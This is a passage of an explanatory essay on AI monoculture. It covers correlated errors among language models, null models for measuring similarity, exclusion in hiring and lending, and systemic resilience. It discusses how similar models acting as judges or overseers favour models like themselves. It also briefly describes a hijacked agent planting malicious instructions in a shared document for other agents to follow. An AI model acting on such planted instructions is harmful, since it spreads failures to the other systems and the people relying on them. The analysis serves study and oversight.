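Pairs of models from the same developer had higher error agreement, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. A shared base architecture added nearly 8 points on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard with that information. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after allowing for shared developers. On HELM, if both models in a pair are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts 13.5 points more error agreement, about six times the effect of a shared developer. The models used in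 a sector could therefore make more similar errors as they improve, even if the sector adds suppliers.

Matching errors also distort the results when one model grades another. Suppose a grading model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its answers serve as the answer key. A weaker model gets 600 right, 550 of them among the grader's 800. Of the 200 questions the grader missed, the weaker model gets 50 right and 150 wrong. If 60 percent of those 150 wrong answers match the grader's, the weaker model receives credit for 550 + 90 = 640 answers, 40 more than it got right. If only a third matched, it would receive credit for 600. A model better than the grader loses credit, because the grader marks its correct answers wrong on questions the grader missed. Kim and colleagues found both effects on HELM, and the inflation was particularly large for weaker models from the grader's own developer.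 They also simulated hiring by firms that screen applicants with similar models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity score that covers all questions, including those a model gets right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models would agree given their accuracy. If their accuracies are *a* and *b* and each question has *k* options, expected agreement is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*k* − 1). A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

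The score also accounts for confidence. Suppose one model gives two options probabilities of 51 and 49 percent, and a second gives them 49 and 51. They choose different answers, although their probabilities are almost identical. A third model gives 99 and 1 percent, so it chooses the same answer as the first but with far more confidence. For each pair of models, Goel and colleagues multiply the two probabilities for each option and add the results. Observed agreement is then about 0.5 both for the first and second models and for the first and third. Comparing only the chosen answers would give 0 for the first pair and 1 for the other.

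Among 130 models, those from different developers were more alike the more accurate they were, as in Kim and colleagues' data. Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the written answers of others. Each judge tended to give higher marks to models similar to itself, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51 percent right and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

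### Easy questions and hard ones

Both studies compare the models' agreement with a null model, which estimates how much independent systems would agree. Both null models treat every question as equally hard, which can make unrelated models look alike.

Suppose two independent models answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and each has an 80 percent chance of getting any question right. On average, both are right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4, so they agree on 68. Suppose instead that 50 of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, while each has a 60 percent chance on the other 50. Each model is still right 80 percent of the time, but they now agree on all 50 easy questions and, on average, 26 of the hard ones, for a total of 76. The models are still independent, yet against a baseline of 68 percent agreement their similarity score is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

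Matching wrong answers raise the same difficulty, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 80 percent of the wrong answers and the others attract 10 percent each, two independent models that are both wrong will choose the same option 66 percent of the time, which is more than the 60 percent on HELM.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan reanalysed both leaderboards with a null model that includes question difficulty. They used item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for exams, to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Each answer option counted as a separate item, so the null model could also account for tempting wrong answers. They then subtracted each model's estimated chance of being right on each item from its actual result, and checked whether the remainders were correlated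 across models. The correlations were strongly positive when they assumed equal difficulty, but shrank substantially when difficulty could vary, and some became slightly negative.

Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so they did not think difficulty explained why more accurate models are more similar. This reasonably answers the claim that hard questions make models alike, but it does not remove the extra agreement that comes from averaging easy and hard questions together.

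Adding difficulty to the null model does not settle which baseline to use, because one can always add something else, such as some models being better at mathematics and others at reading. Jo and colleagues prove that a detailed enough null model can account for any agreement. It needs only a separate type of question for every pattern of results. If models A and B get a question right and C gets it wrong, the question is assigned to a type that A and B always get right and C always gets wrong, which leaves no agreement to explain. When the researchers gave each model up to 64 separate abilities instead of one, the remaining correlations shrank towards zero.

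The difficulty estimates also come from the models under study, so a monoculture is hardest to detect when it includes all of them. Imagine ten copies of one model, all of which fail the same 200 of 1,000 questions. An analyst with data only on these ten would conclude that 800 questions are trivial and 200 impossible. Even independent models would be expected to agree on every question at those difficulties, so the copies would show no excess agreement. Adding other models that could answer many of the 200 would reveal the shared failure.

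Jo and colleagues showed this with models that predict whether a person earns over $50,000. Forty random forest models seemed uncorrelated when analysed only with each other, but correlations appeared among them as the researchers added other kinds of model to the analysis. The same happened with OpenAI's models on the HELM benchmark.

They recommend choosing a diverse set of models and questions, and justifying in advance which kinds of agreement the null model should account for. For example, an analyst must decide whether to treat agreement due to shared training data as background or as the thing to measure. The analyst should then repeat the calculation with other reasonable null models and investigate any differences.

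When Jo and colleagues followed this advice, they could not tell whether there was monoculture on HELM. Its models may be independent after accounting for difficulty, or they may be too alike for the data to show their dependence. On Hugging Face, the models fell into two groups that matched who had built them and from what, rather than what they were good at, and the paper concludes that some monoculture exists there.

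### Forecasts that miss together

The choice of baseline matters even more for forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to predict the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors, measured as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and concludes that the models work almost like a single source.

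However, errors calculated this way can be highly correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose 30 percent of the events happen, and two people invent forecasts at random, with an average of 30 percent and a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.84, because both include the same outcome. So a correlation of 0.77 is not by itself evidence of shared flaws. The human range would help if it came from the same 568 questions, but Spiro takes it from earlier research.

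All three models overestimated how likely events were to happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. They share this fault, although three models would all err in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced human forecasts on Metaculus, but the test would have missed a small effect.

### Difficulty judged from outside

Analysts can avoid part of the problem by taking difficulty from a source other than the models they are comparing. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used sentence pairs that 100 people had already labelled, and treated disagreement among those people as a sign of difficulty. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation ρ of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number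 of independent votes:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Kohli estimates that the nine models' majority vote would have been 22 points more accurate if they had made independent errors. Question difficulty explained only 6.8 percent of this gap, or 13.5 percent when Kohli divided the questions into finer difficulty levels. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these shared mistakes, the models reported a contradiction where most people saw none, which looks more like the result of a shared habit than of hard questions. Human panels had more effective votes than the models, between 4.0 and 5.8.

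But a question that people find easy may be hard for any system that learns from text. If so, how much people disagree on a question understates how hard it is for models. That difficulty could equally be described as a blind spot that all these systems share, which a measure of monoculture should detect. We can't use data to choose between these descriptions, because they differ in whether the analyst counts the shared difficulty as part of the baseline.

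Kohli's panel included models from 2024 and 2025. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer ones in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. The three were right about 92 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, far above the 0.20 for five small open-weight models (ones anyone can download). If two models are each wrong in 8 percent of cases, both would be wrong in 0.6 percent of cases if their errors were independent, but in nearly 5 percent if the correlation were 0.56.

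Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for question difficulty, which they estimated from the open-weight models. The average correlation between leading models hardly changed on one set of questions (0.465 before and 0.467 after) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. These results suggest that difficulty does not fully explain the correlation. The adjustment is imperfect, though, because the questions that are hard for a small model may not be the ones that are hard for Claude Opus 5.

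Mistakes in the answer key could also account for part of the result. Suppose 3 percent of the official answers are wrong and two independent models each really err 5 percent of the time. Both models usually choose the better answer in the mislabelled cases, so both are marked wrong. They then appear to be about 92 percent accurate, with an error correlation of 0.33. The same faulty key would produce a correlation of only 0.07 between a strong model and one that is really right two-thirds of the time. Hossain and colleagues report that same correlation for pairs of leading and open-weight models. They found that random mistakes in the key had little effect, but they tested this only on the open-weight models, which make so many errors that a few bad labels matter little. I would want someone to recheck the cases that all three leading models got "wrong" before I relied on the 0.56 figure.

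### Changing supplier or changing errors

Companies that want independent checks often choose models from different developers. Two more measurements help show how well this works. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 models from nine providers on standard test questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether 15 open-weight models accepted false claims, using probes (simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity).

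| Study | Error correlation, same family or developer | Error correlation, different ones |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, one type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |

None of these figures adjusts for difficulty, so they may all be too high. The differences within each row are more reliable, and most are small. Adding a supplier improves the Herfindahl index immediately but may barely increase error diversity.

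A supervisor also can't assume that models from two particular developers will be alike or different. In Kohli's data, Claude and Gemini were the most closely correlated of 36 pairs, at 0.60. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which measures how far models' responses deviate across 62 tasks, puts Claude and Gemini at 0.12 and most of the other models at about 0.90 with one another. The studies used different tasks and measures, so a supervisor would need results from the task the systems perform.

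Even a real fall in correlation may not reduce the number of shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues use a standard identity for two models with error rates *p* and *q*:

shared errors = *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

The correlation between two models' errors (ρ) is, on its own, a poor guide to how many mistakes will get past both. If both models err 10 percent of the time and ρ is 0.36, they share errors in 4.2 percent of cases. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, with ρ at 0.26, reduces this to 3.3 percent. But if the replacement errs 15 percent of the time, the figure is 4.3 percent, slightly higher than before the switch. In the paper's data, choosing models from different families changed the rate of shared errors by about one percentage point at most, and with a second type of probe the rate rose slightly. Across all pairs, the rate of shared errors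 ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent.

### All models wrong at once

If model A wrongly refuses a loan applicant, she can still get a loan from a lender that uses model B or C. She is shut out only if all three models are wrong about her, and the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often that happens. For example, if each model is wrong half the time and their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong in 12.5 percent of cases. But if the first two models' errors are independent and the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, every pair is still uncorrelated, yet all three are wrong in 25 percent of cases. If the third is instead wrong exactly when only one of the first two is wrong, every pair is again uncorrelated, but all three are never wrong at once.

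Chen tested this on 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, while a statistical model built from their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. Because the 5.2 percent figure rests on only 17 problems, it has a wide uncertainty range, from about 3 to 8 percent. On graduate-level science questions, universal failure was much clearer when models had to write their own answers, with all of them failing on the same 12.7 percent of questions. Multiple-choice tests can hide such failures because when many models choose among a few options, at least one is likely to be right by luck.

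Evidence on decisions about people is more reassuring. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) examined 50 language models on six prediction tasks. They found that the models were similar but rarely all turned down the same person. Even rewording the instructions to a single model produced some variety. This result applies when decision-makers use many models. The ten lenders use only three, so there are fewer chances for one model to disagree.

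It makes no difference to an applicant whether three models refused her because her case was hard or because they learned from the same flawed data. The raw rate at which all models fail the same person is therefore the right measure of how often people are shut out. A supervisor deciding whether to require a fourth model also needs to know why the three failed. A fourth model could help if it lacks an avoidable flaw that the others share. If the case is hard for every possible system, another model won't help, but a human reviewer might. The supervisor therefore needs a null model that accounts for case difficulty, and should publish the result under several null models.

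All these calculations require someone to know the right answers, which lenders often don't. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial solution based on contradictions. They give two models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and if both models accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. An analyst who didn't know which claims were true could still be sure that the models shared at least 6 errors.

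A supervisor could adapt this for lending by submitting each test application twice, the second time with a higher income and nothing else changed. If models A and B both approve the weaker version and refuse the stronger one, they have made the same mistake, whichever decision was wrong. Counting these cases gives only a minimum for the number of shared mistakes. If a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, the count will be zero, even if the models all refuse the same creditworthy people at both incomes.

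## Whether a more diverse set of AI systems is better

The number of mistakes that AI systems share is a useful score only if having fewer shared mistakes is good or reliably leads to something good. Critics of *monoculture*, in which many decisions rest on one AI system or on systems that behave alike, argue that it can lower the quality of decisions, shut the same people out everywhere, waste independent judgement, and leave unfamiliar candidates untried. They have developed most of these arguments for hiring, and some depend on features of hiring that other decisions lack.

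### When a better algorithm makes worse decisions

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that two firms can each have good reason to replace their own recruiters with a more accurate shared algorithm, yet both end up with worse hires. In their model, the firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order, taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can get its ranking from its own recruiter, whose errors are independent of the other recruiter's, or from an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

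Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, one of the standard models of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. If each such pair makes a ranking 2 times less likely for a recruiter and 2.15 times less likely for the algorithm, the recruiter puts the best candidate first 57.1 percent of the time and the algorithm 59.5 percent. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires:

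| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.36 | 6.17 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it, and each gets 6.17, down from 6.21 before. The shared ranking puts the best candidate last 12.9 percent of the time, and then neither firm hires that person. With separate recruiters, the second firm often hires the best candidate when the first firm fails to, so that candidate goes unhired only 11.6 percent of the time.

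The loss here is less than 1 percent. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. One example, with three firms and four candidates, gives 0.551 against 0.552, and another gives a loss of about 4 percent. Sharing also produces a loss only within a narrow range of accuracy. In the example above, the algorithm must put the best candidate first between about 59.3 and 60.5 percent of the time. Above that range sharing is better, and below it the firms would not both adopt the algorithm. Under another standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference.

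Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, put a limit on the damage by proving that when firms choose their own advisers, the people they hire are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible arrangement. (Robert Kleinberg wrote this paper with Sinanaj and Tardos; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) The proof looks at the people each firm would hire in that best arrangement. If other firms have already hired most of them, little value is lost. If they are still available, the firm could get them by changing adviser, so it would already have changed.

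Kleinberg and colleagues find this reassuring, although losing half the value would be serious. The guarantee also requires each adviser to put any two candidates in the right order more often than the wrong one. If advisers can violate this condition badly enough, the loss has no limit. A model biased against good candidates from some group could violate it, and this case worries critics most.

### Shut out everywhere

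A shared model may concentrate harm on a few people, even if its decisions are no worse on average. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2021) argues that an arbitrary decision by one algorithm is not usually a moral problem, but becomes one when the same algorithm, or several based on the same data, excludes a person from a broad range of opportunities. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *outcome homogenization* for the extent to which the same people get the same result from different systems. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) connects this worry to equal opportunity, since it undermines equal opportunity if the same people keep losing out across many parts of life.

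The *systemic exclusion rate* is the share of applicants whom no firm interviews. Kim and colleagues estimated it by having 20 language models rate real résumés against job descriptions. In their simulation, every firm was hiring for the same job and interviewed the top quarter of its own ranking. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, the rate would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, the rate was about 20 percent, roughly what five or six independent firms would produce. If all the firms shared a single model, it would be 75 percent. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuited to the job, and the rate doesn't distinguish them from those the models misjudged.

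There is also evidence from real job applications. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes records from pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games and tells employers whom to consider. The records cover about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none, which is more than expected by chance. Every applicant would have been recommended by at least one pymetrics model, so people could get a recommendation by applying more widely. But they would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting none below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

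Models that are better at choosing qualified candidates can also exclude more people. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. Each model repeatedly chose which of two candidates to call for an interview. Post-training made the models better at choosing people whose skills and experience fitted the job, but it also made their decisions more alike, and the systemic exclusion rate rose from 5.6 to 17.3 percent. The models also became 3.6 percent less likely to call back older applicants. After post-training, exclusion rates for groups defined by age, race and gender ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent. The overall rate therefore reflects both agreement about who is qualified, which employers want, and a shared bias against older people.

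### The same number of jobs

Raghavan, who helped prove the 2021 theorem, has since questioned much of the case against monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that getting a job is what matters to applicants, and that an interview that doesn't lead to one is usually worth little. If 60 people apply for 30 jobs, 30 go without whether the firms use one algorithm or thirty. Even under a shared ranking, an applicant rejected by one firm can be hired by another, because once the first firm hires its top choice, the runner-up is at the top of the second firm's list.

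Kim and colleagues ran a second simulation with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. The applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the top candidates received several offers and could choose. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of a job when firms shared a model, but raised it about sevenfold when firms ranked applicants at random.

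Hedden and Raghavan use a small example to show that a shared algorithm need not raise anyone's risk of exclusion. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C, with Firm 1 choosing first, and every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, C goes without a job in two of the six possible orders, a chance of one in three. If they rank separately, there are 36 pairs of orders. C goes without a job in the six pairs where Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 prefers B to C, and in the six where Firm 1 hires B and Firm 2 prefers A to C, so the chance is again one in three.

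A candidate ranked by many different algorithms can be rejected by every firm without being last on any list. If each firm hires one person and they all have different first choices, a candidate who is second on every list gets no job.

A social group's risk of exclusion can also be higher under either a shared algorithm or a mixture. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, a shared one is certain to exclude a whole group, but a mixture may not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one cannot exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could by chance. Bone and colleagues' results suggest that models may also have the same bias, since eight of their ten models shifted against older applicants after post-training. Replacing one model with several offers little protection against a bias that most of them have.

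Another objection, from *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* (2025), is that people have a serious complaint if they have a claim to something but never had any chance of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that some applicants have stronger claims to a job than others, so it may be fair for the strongest to win every time. Even if the fair chances for two people were 90 and 10 percent, giving them 100 and 0 would be closer to fair than giving them 50 each.

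Separate algorithms can leave the same people jobless every year, which critics might also worry a shared algorithm would do. If two firms each hire one of three applicants, and Firm 1 prefers A to B to C while Firm 2 prefers C to B to A, B is left jobless. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is jobless again. If both had used Firm 1's ranking and then reversed it, C would have been jobless the first year and A the second.

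### When one approval doesn't use up a place

This reply works because the number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people are hired whichever algorithms firms use. If firms hired everyone above a fixed score, using different algorithms would get more people hired. Hedden and Raghavan answer that this assumes more jobs exist, which is a fair objection for hiring. They think lending is roughly similar, since lenders have limited money and a borrower needs only one mortgage on a house.

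I find this less convincing for lending. A bank that wrongly refuses a creditworthy borrower may buy bonds with the money instead of lending it to another applicant. To the extent that lenders approve everyone below a certain level of risk, a second model with different errors leads to loans that would not otherwise be made, and the worry about exclusion applies fully. It applies even more clearly to disability benefits or medical diagnosis, where wrongly refusing one person usually doesn't give anyone else a place.

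But fixed thresholds also create a cost. A creditworthy person needs only one lender to judge correctly, while someone who will default needs only one lender to make a mistake. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants are creditworthy, each model misjudges 10 percent of both groups, the models' errors are independent, and everyone applies to every lender. The last column counts each wrongly refused person as one unit of harm and each bad loan as five:

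| Number of models | Creditworthy people refused everywhere | Bad risks approved somewhere | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 140 |
| 2 | 9 | 19 | 104 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 27.1 | 136.4 |

Two models are best in this example. With a third, about eight more creditworthy applicants get a loan, but so do about eight more bad risks. Real models' errors overlap, so each additional model would change both numbers by less. Lenders that noticed the extra defaults might also tighten their thresholds, which would undo part of the benefit.

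### Pooled judgement and unfamiliar candidates

Hedden and Raghavan take the arguments about information more seriously. Several independent evaluators have more information between them than any one does. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, firms hired better people when each used its own estimate of a candidate's quality than when they all shared one equally accurate estimate. They did best when they shared an algorithm that averaged the separate estimates, because every decision then used all the available information.

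An *ensemble*, a single algorithm built from many, could therefore answer this objection, but it may be hard to build. If one firm uses a personality test and another uses social media profiles, a central supplier would have to collect both for every applicant. Competing firms may not want to share what they know. Combining the opinions of every recruiter in an industry could also cost more than automation saves.

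Diversity is also less valuable when the more diverse systems are less accurate. In Kim and colleagues' job market, the best-qualified applicants were most likely to find work when firms used each AI company's latest model. Those models were more alike than a random selection of models, but also more accurate.

Hedden and Raghavan think the argument about unfamiliar candidates is perhaps the strongest. If the first few recruiters scroll past someone's profile, a hiring platform may stop showing it, so nobody finds out whether that person was any good. They model this with two slot machines that pay out at unknown rates. Each player picks the machine with the better record so far. If the better machine has an unlucky start, players who share one record may abandon it for good. If players are split into groups with separate records, at least one group is more likely to stick with it. Hedden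 and Raghavan prove that, given enough time, separate groups identify the better machine more often.

Hiring forces some exploration, because firms can't all employ the same person and most have to go further down the list. Even so, separate algorithms did better than an equally good shared one in a simulation of 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring. As before, an ensemble that started with all the separate algorithms' information hired better people than they did, and society ended up knowing about as much about who the best candidates were. Large platforms also deliberately show some lower-ranked results to learn from them. The objection is therefore strongest against shared systems that always choose what looks best now.

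### One fault and one repair

A shared system has an advantage when faults need correcting. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on a single ranking than when they result from many algorithms interacting. One repair can then reach everyone, but the fault also affects everyone until someone repairs it.

Suppose faulty AI models cause ten wrongful refusals a month at each of ten lenders, and investigators need 100 complaints to recognise a fault. If the lenders share one model and pool their complaints, investigators find the fault after one month and 100 refusals. If each lender uses a different model with a different fault, finding all the faults takes ten months and 1,000 refusals, and each model needs its own repair. However, under the shared model, the same ten people may receive all 100 refusals and be unable to borrow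 from any of the lenders, while most people refused under separate models can get a loan from another lender. If the lenders share a model but don't pool their complaints, finding the fault also takes ten months, and those ten people still can't get a loan.

The pymetrics data suggest that relying on one supplier does not make bias obvious. US regulators treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. Across all applications combined, no racial group fell below that level, and the company's own researchers had found no problem. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6 percent of positions. They could do this because one company held the records for 156 employers and agreed to share them.

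Some errors are harder to find when everyone uses the same system. If every lender refuses the same people, there is no repayment record to show that the refusals were wrong. When lenders use different models, one may lend to someone another refused, and that borrower's repayment record is evidence of whether the refusal was wrong.

### Whether sameness lasts

Most of this work looks at a single round of decisions, but *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market for 30 days. Each day, 50 AI agents ranked their preferred carriers from a list of 20. Carriers had limited capacity, raised their prices when demand exceeded it, and earned customer ratings as they completed jobs.

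On the first day, between 14 and 37 of the 50 agents, depending on the run, had the same first choice of carrier. When Ezaki and colleagues gave the same set of carriers to agents running on GPT, Claude and Gemini, all three models had the same favourite. The three most popular carriers together received 79 percent of first choices on the first day, but their share settled at 42 percent by the end of the month. It would have been 18 percent if agents had chosen at random. Full carriers turned work away, so agents went to others, including newcomers with no ratings. Slower price changes delayed this spread but did not change its final extent. The adjustment raised average prices by about 80 percent and halved customers' net benefit.

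The most effective change to the market's rules was to show agents how much capacity each carrier had left that day. The top three carriers' final share was 29 percent with this information and 46 percent without it, and customers' net benefit more than doubled. Dividing the agents among the three models gave 41 percent, too close to 46 to count as a clear effect in five runs. Ezaki and colleagues conclude that what a platform displays matters more than which models its users choose. But in this market, a well-chosen single model spread demand better than the mixture did. When every agent ran on Claude, the top three carriers' final share was between 25 and 31 percent.

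The agents all had nearly identical instructions, so real companies would probably agree less on the first day. Carriers in the simulation also couldn't go out of business or change their strategy to attract AI customers. Still, the study gives a good reason to measure concentration after a market has had time to respond. When a popular carrier fills up, its customers go to other carriers. A lender's model has no capacity limit on refusing the same person repeatedly, so refused borrowers may not benefit from a similar correction.

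### Different models from the same data

If diversity is worth having, it matters how hard it is to create. *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines whether a supplier with one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. The answer depends on why a model fails. Training involves random choices, and if these lead a model to wrongly refuse an applicant in 10 percent of training runs, three independent runs will all refuse her only 0.1 percent of the time. The paper proves that retraining on the same data reduces shared failures in this way for certain stable learning methods, as long as a single run usually judges the person correctly.

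Retraining a model doesn't help an applicant if the data contain nobody like her. Suppose qualified people with an unusual work history make up 0.1 percent of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37 percent chance of including none of them, and every model trained on that sample may then refuse all such applicants. The sample would need about 4,600 people to bring that chance below 1 percent. A lender that buys three models from one supplier could therefore be protected against random errors but not against gaps in the data.

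### Which diversity, and how much

People wrongly refused by one system need another that doesn't make the same mistake, so the relevant property is error diversity. The case for using it as a criterion is strongest where one approval is enough, places aren't limited, and a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful approval. Decisions about welfare benefits and much of lending can meet these conditions. A suitable measure would be the share of qualified people whom every available system refuses, reported together with the share of unqualified people whom at least one accepts.

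When the number of jobs or university places is fixed, that share is a poor measure of how many people end up without one. Measuring the quality of the people selected, and whether particular groups keep losing out, is more useful. A good ensemble could do well on both measures and still score zero for diversity.

The best amount of diversity depends on the decision. In the lending example, two models did the least harm when a bad loan counted five times as much as a wrongful refusal. If a bad loan counted twenty times as much, one model would be best. Pharmacies that screen for forged prescriptions are closer to the second case, because a forger whom nine pharmacies turn away can still succeed if the tenth uses a different model that misses the forgery.

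## Resilience when many systems fail together

Having several different AI systems also matters when one of them stops working. If model A goes down, six of the ten lenders can't screen anyone, but the other four still can. Resilience is how much function an ecosystem keeps during a shock like this, and how fast it recovers the rest.

### Depth and duration

Suppose model A is down for ten days and the six lenders that use it have no fallback. The sector screens 40 percent of its normal volume during the outage, so it loses six days' worth of screening. Now suppose the outage lasts 20 days, but officers at the six lenders can screen half their applications by hand. The sector screens 70 percent of its normal volume and again loses six days' worth. Engineers often multiply depth by duration in this way, but the total doesn't show how long each applicant waits. In the shorter outage, every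 applicant to the six lenders waits up to ten days. In the longer one, half of them get an answer at once and the others may wait nearly three weeks, which is too long for someone who has two weeks to complete a house purchase.

Measuring resilience also requires defining what counts as functioning. A lender that refused every applicant while model A was down could still report that it had answered every application on time. Counting correct decisions would be better but much harder.

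Reliability, unlike resilience, describes how rarely a single system fails. Model A might fail only once in ten years, but the sector will cope badly if by then no officer remembers how to judge an application. A model that fails every month does less damage if staff can switch to a backup in five minutes, and the frequent failures give them more practice at switching.

Diversity is one possible cause of resilience, but a sector that runs on one model can still be resilient if it has enough trained staff to work without the model. Having three very different models may not make a sector resilient if they all run in the same data centre, because one power cut could stop all three.

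### Three routes to a joint failure

A power cut at a data centre is a failure of a *shared component*. The component could also be a model, a software library or a set of passwords.

Systems that share nothing can still fail together through *similar behaviour under the same input*. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe a future electricity grid in which trading agents follow one another and make prices swing. Nothing breaks, and each agent may be working as intended. In lending, a sudden fall in house prices could lead models A, B and C all to refuse nearly everyone in the same week. Error agreement gives some warning of this, but only for the kinds of case researchers have tested.

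*Contagion* occurs when one system's failure causes another to fail. For example, a hijacked agent might write malicious instructions into a shared document, and other agents might then read and follow them.

A backup from another supplier helps if the original supplier's model goes down, but not if both systems react to falling house prices in the same way. It also may not stop contagion if the two systems exchange documents.

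### What more systems can't fix

If each of *n* systems fails with probability *p* in a given period, and the failures of every pair have correlation *r*, the share of systems that fail has this variance:

variance = *p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

The variance is a sum of *n* terms for the individual systems and *n*(*n* − 1) terms for pairs, all divided by *n*². As *n* grows, the individual terms shrink to nothing but the pair terms don't, so the variance never falls below *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 1 percent, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) changes as follows:

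| Number of systems | Independent failures | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 points | 5.3 points |
| 100 | 1.0 point | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |

Suppose each model used by the ten lenders has a 1 percent chance of failing on any day. If every lender had its own independent model, six or more would fail together about once every 13 million years. With six lenders on model A, that many would fail together one day in a hundred. An average of 0.1 lenders would be down each day in both cases, so a supervisor who tracked only average downtime would see no difference.

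Lenders on the same model always fail together, and they make up 18 of the 45 possible pairs, so the average correlation is 0.4. Putting this into the formula gives a variance of 0.46 × *p*(1 − *p*), and 0.46 is also the Herfindahl index of the three models' market shares. The index is therefore a good measure of how much the failed share varies from day to day, as long as models A, B and C fail independently. It does not measure *p*, which may itself depend on market share. As *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* points out, a flaw in a widely used model is worth more to an attacker and may be no harder to find.

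### Common causes

Engineers who design nuclear plants face the same problem with backup pumps and generators. Their simplest tool is the *beta factor model*, which assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable every component of that kind at once, such as a flood or a mistake in maintenance. The chance that all *n* components fail is then approximately:

β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]^*n*

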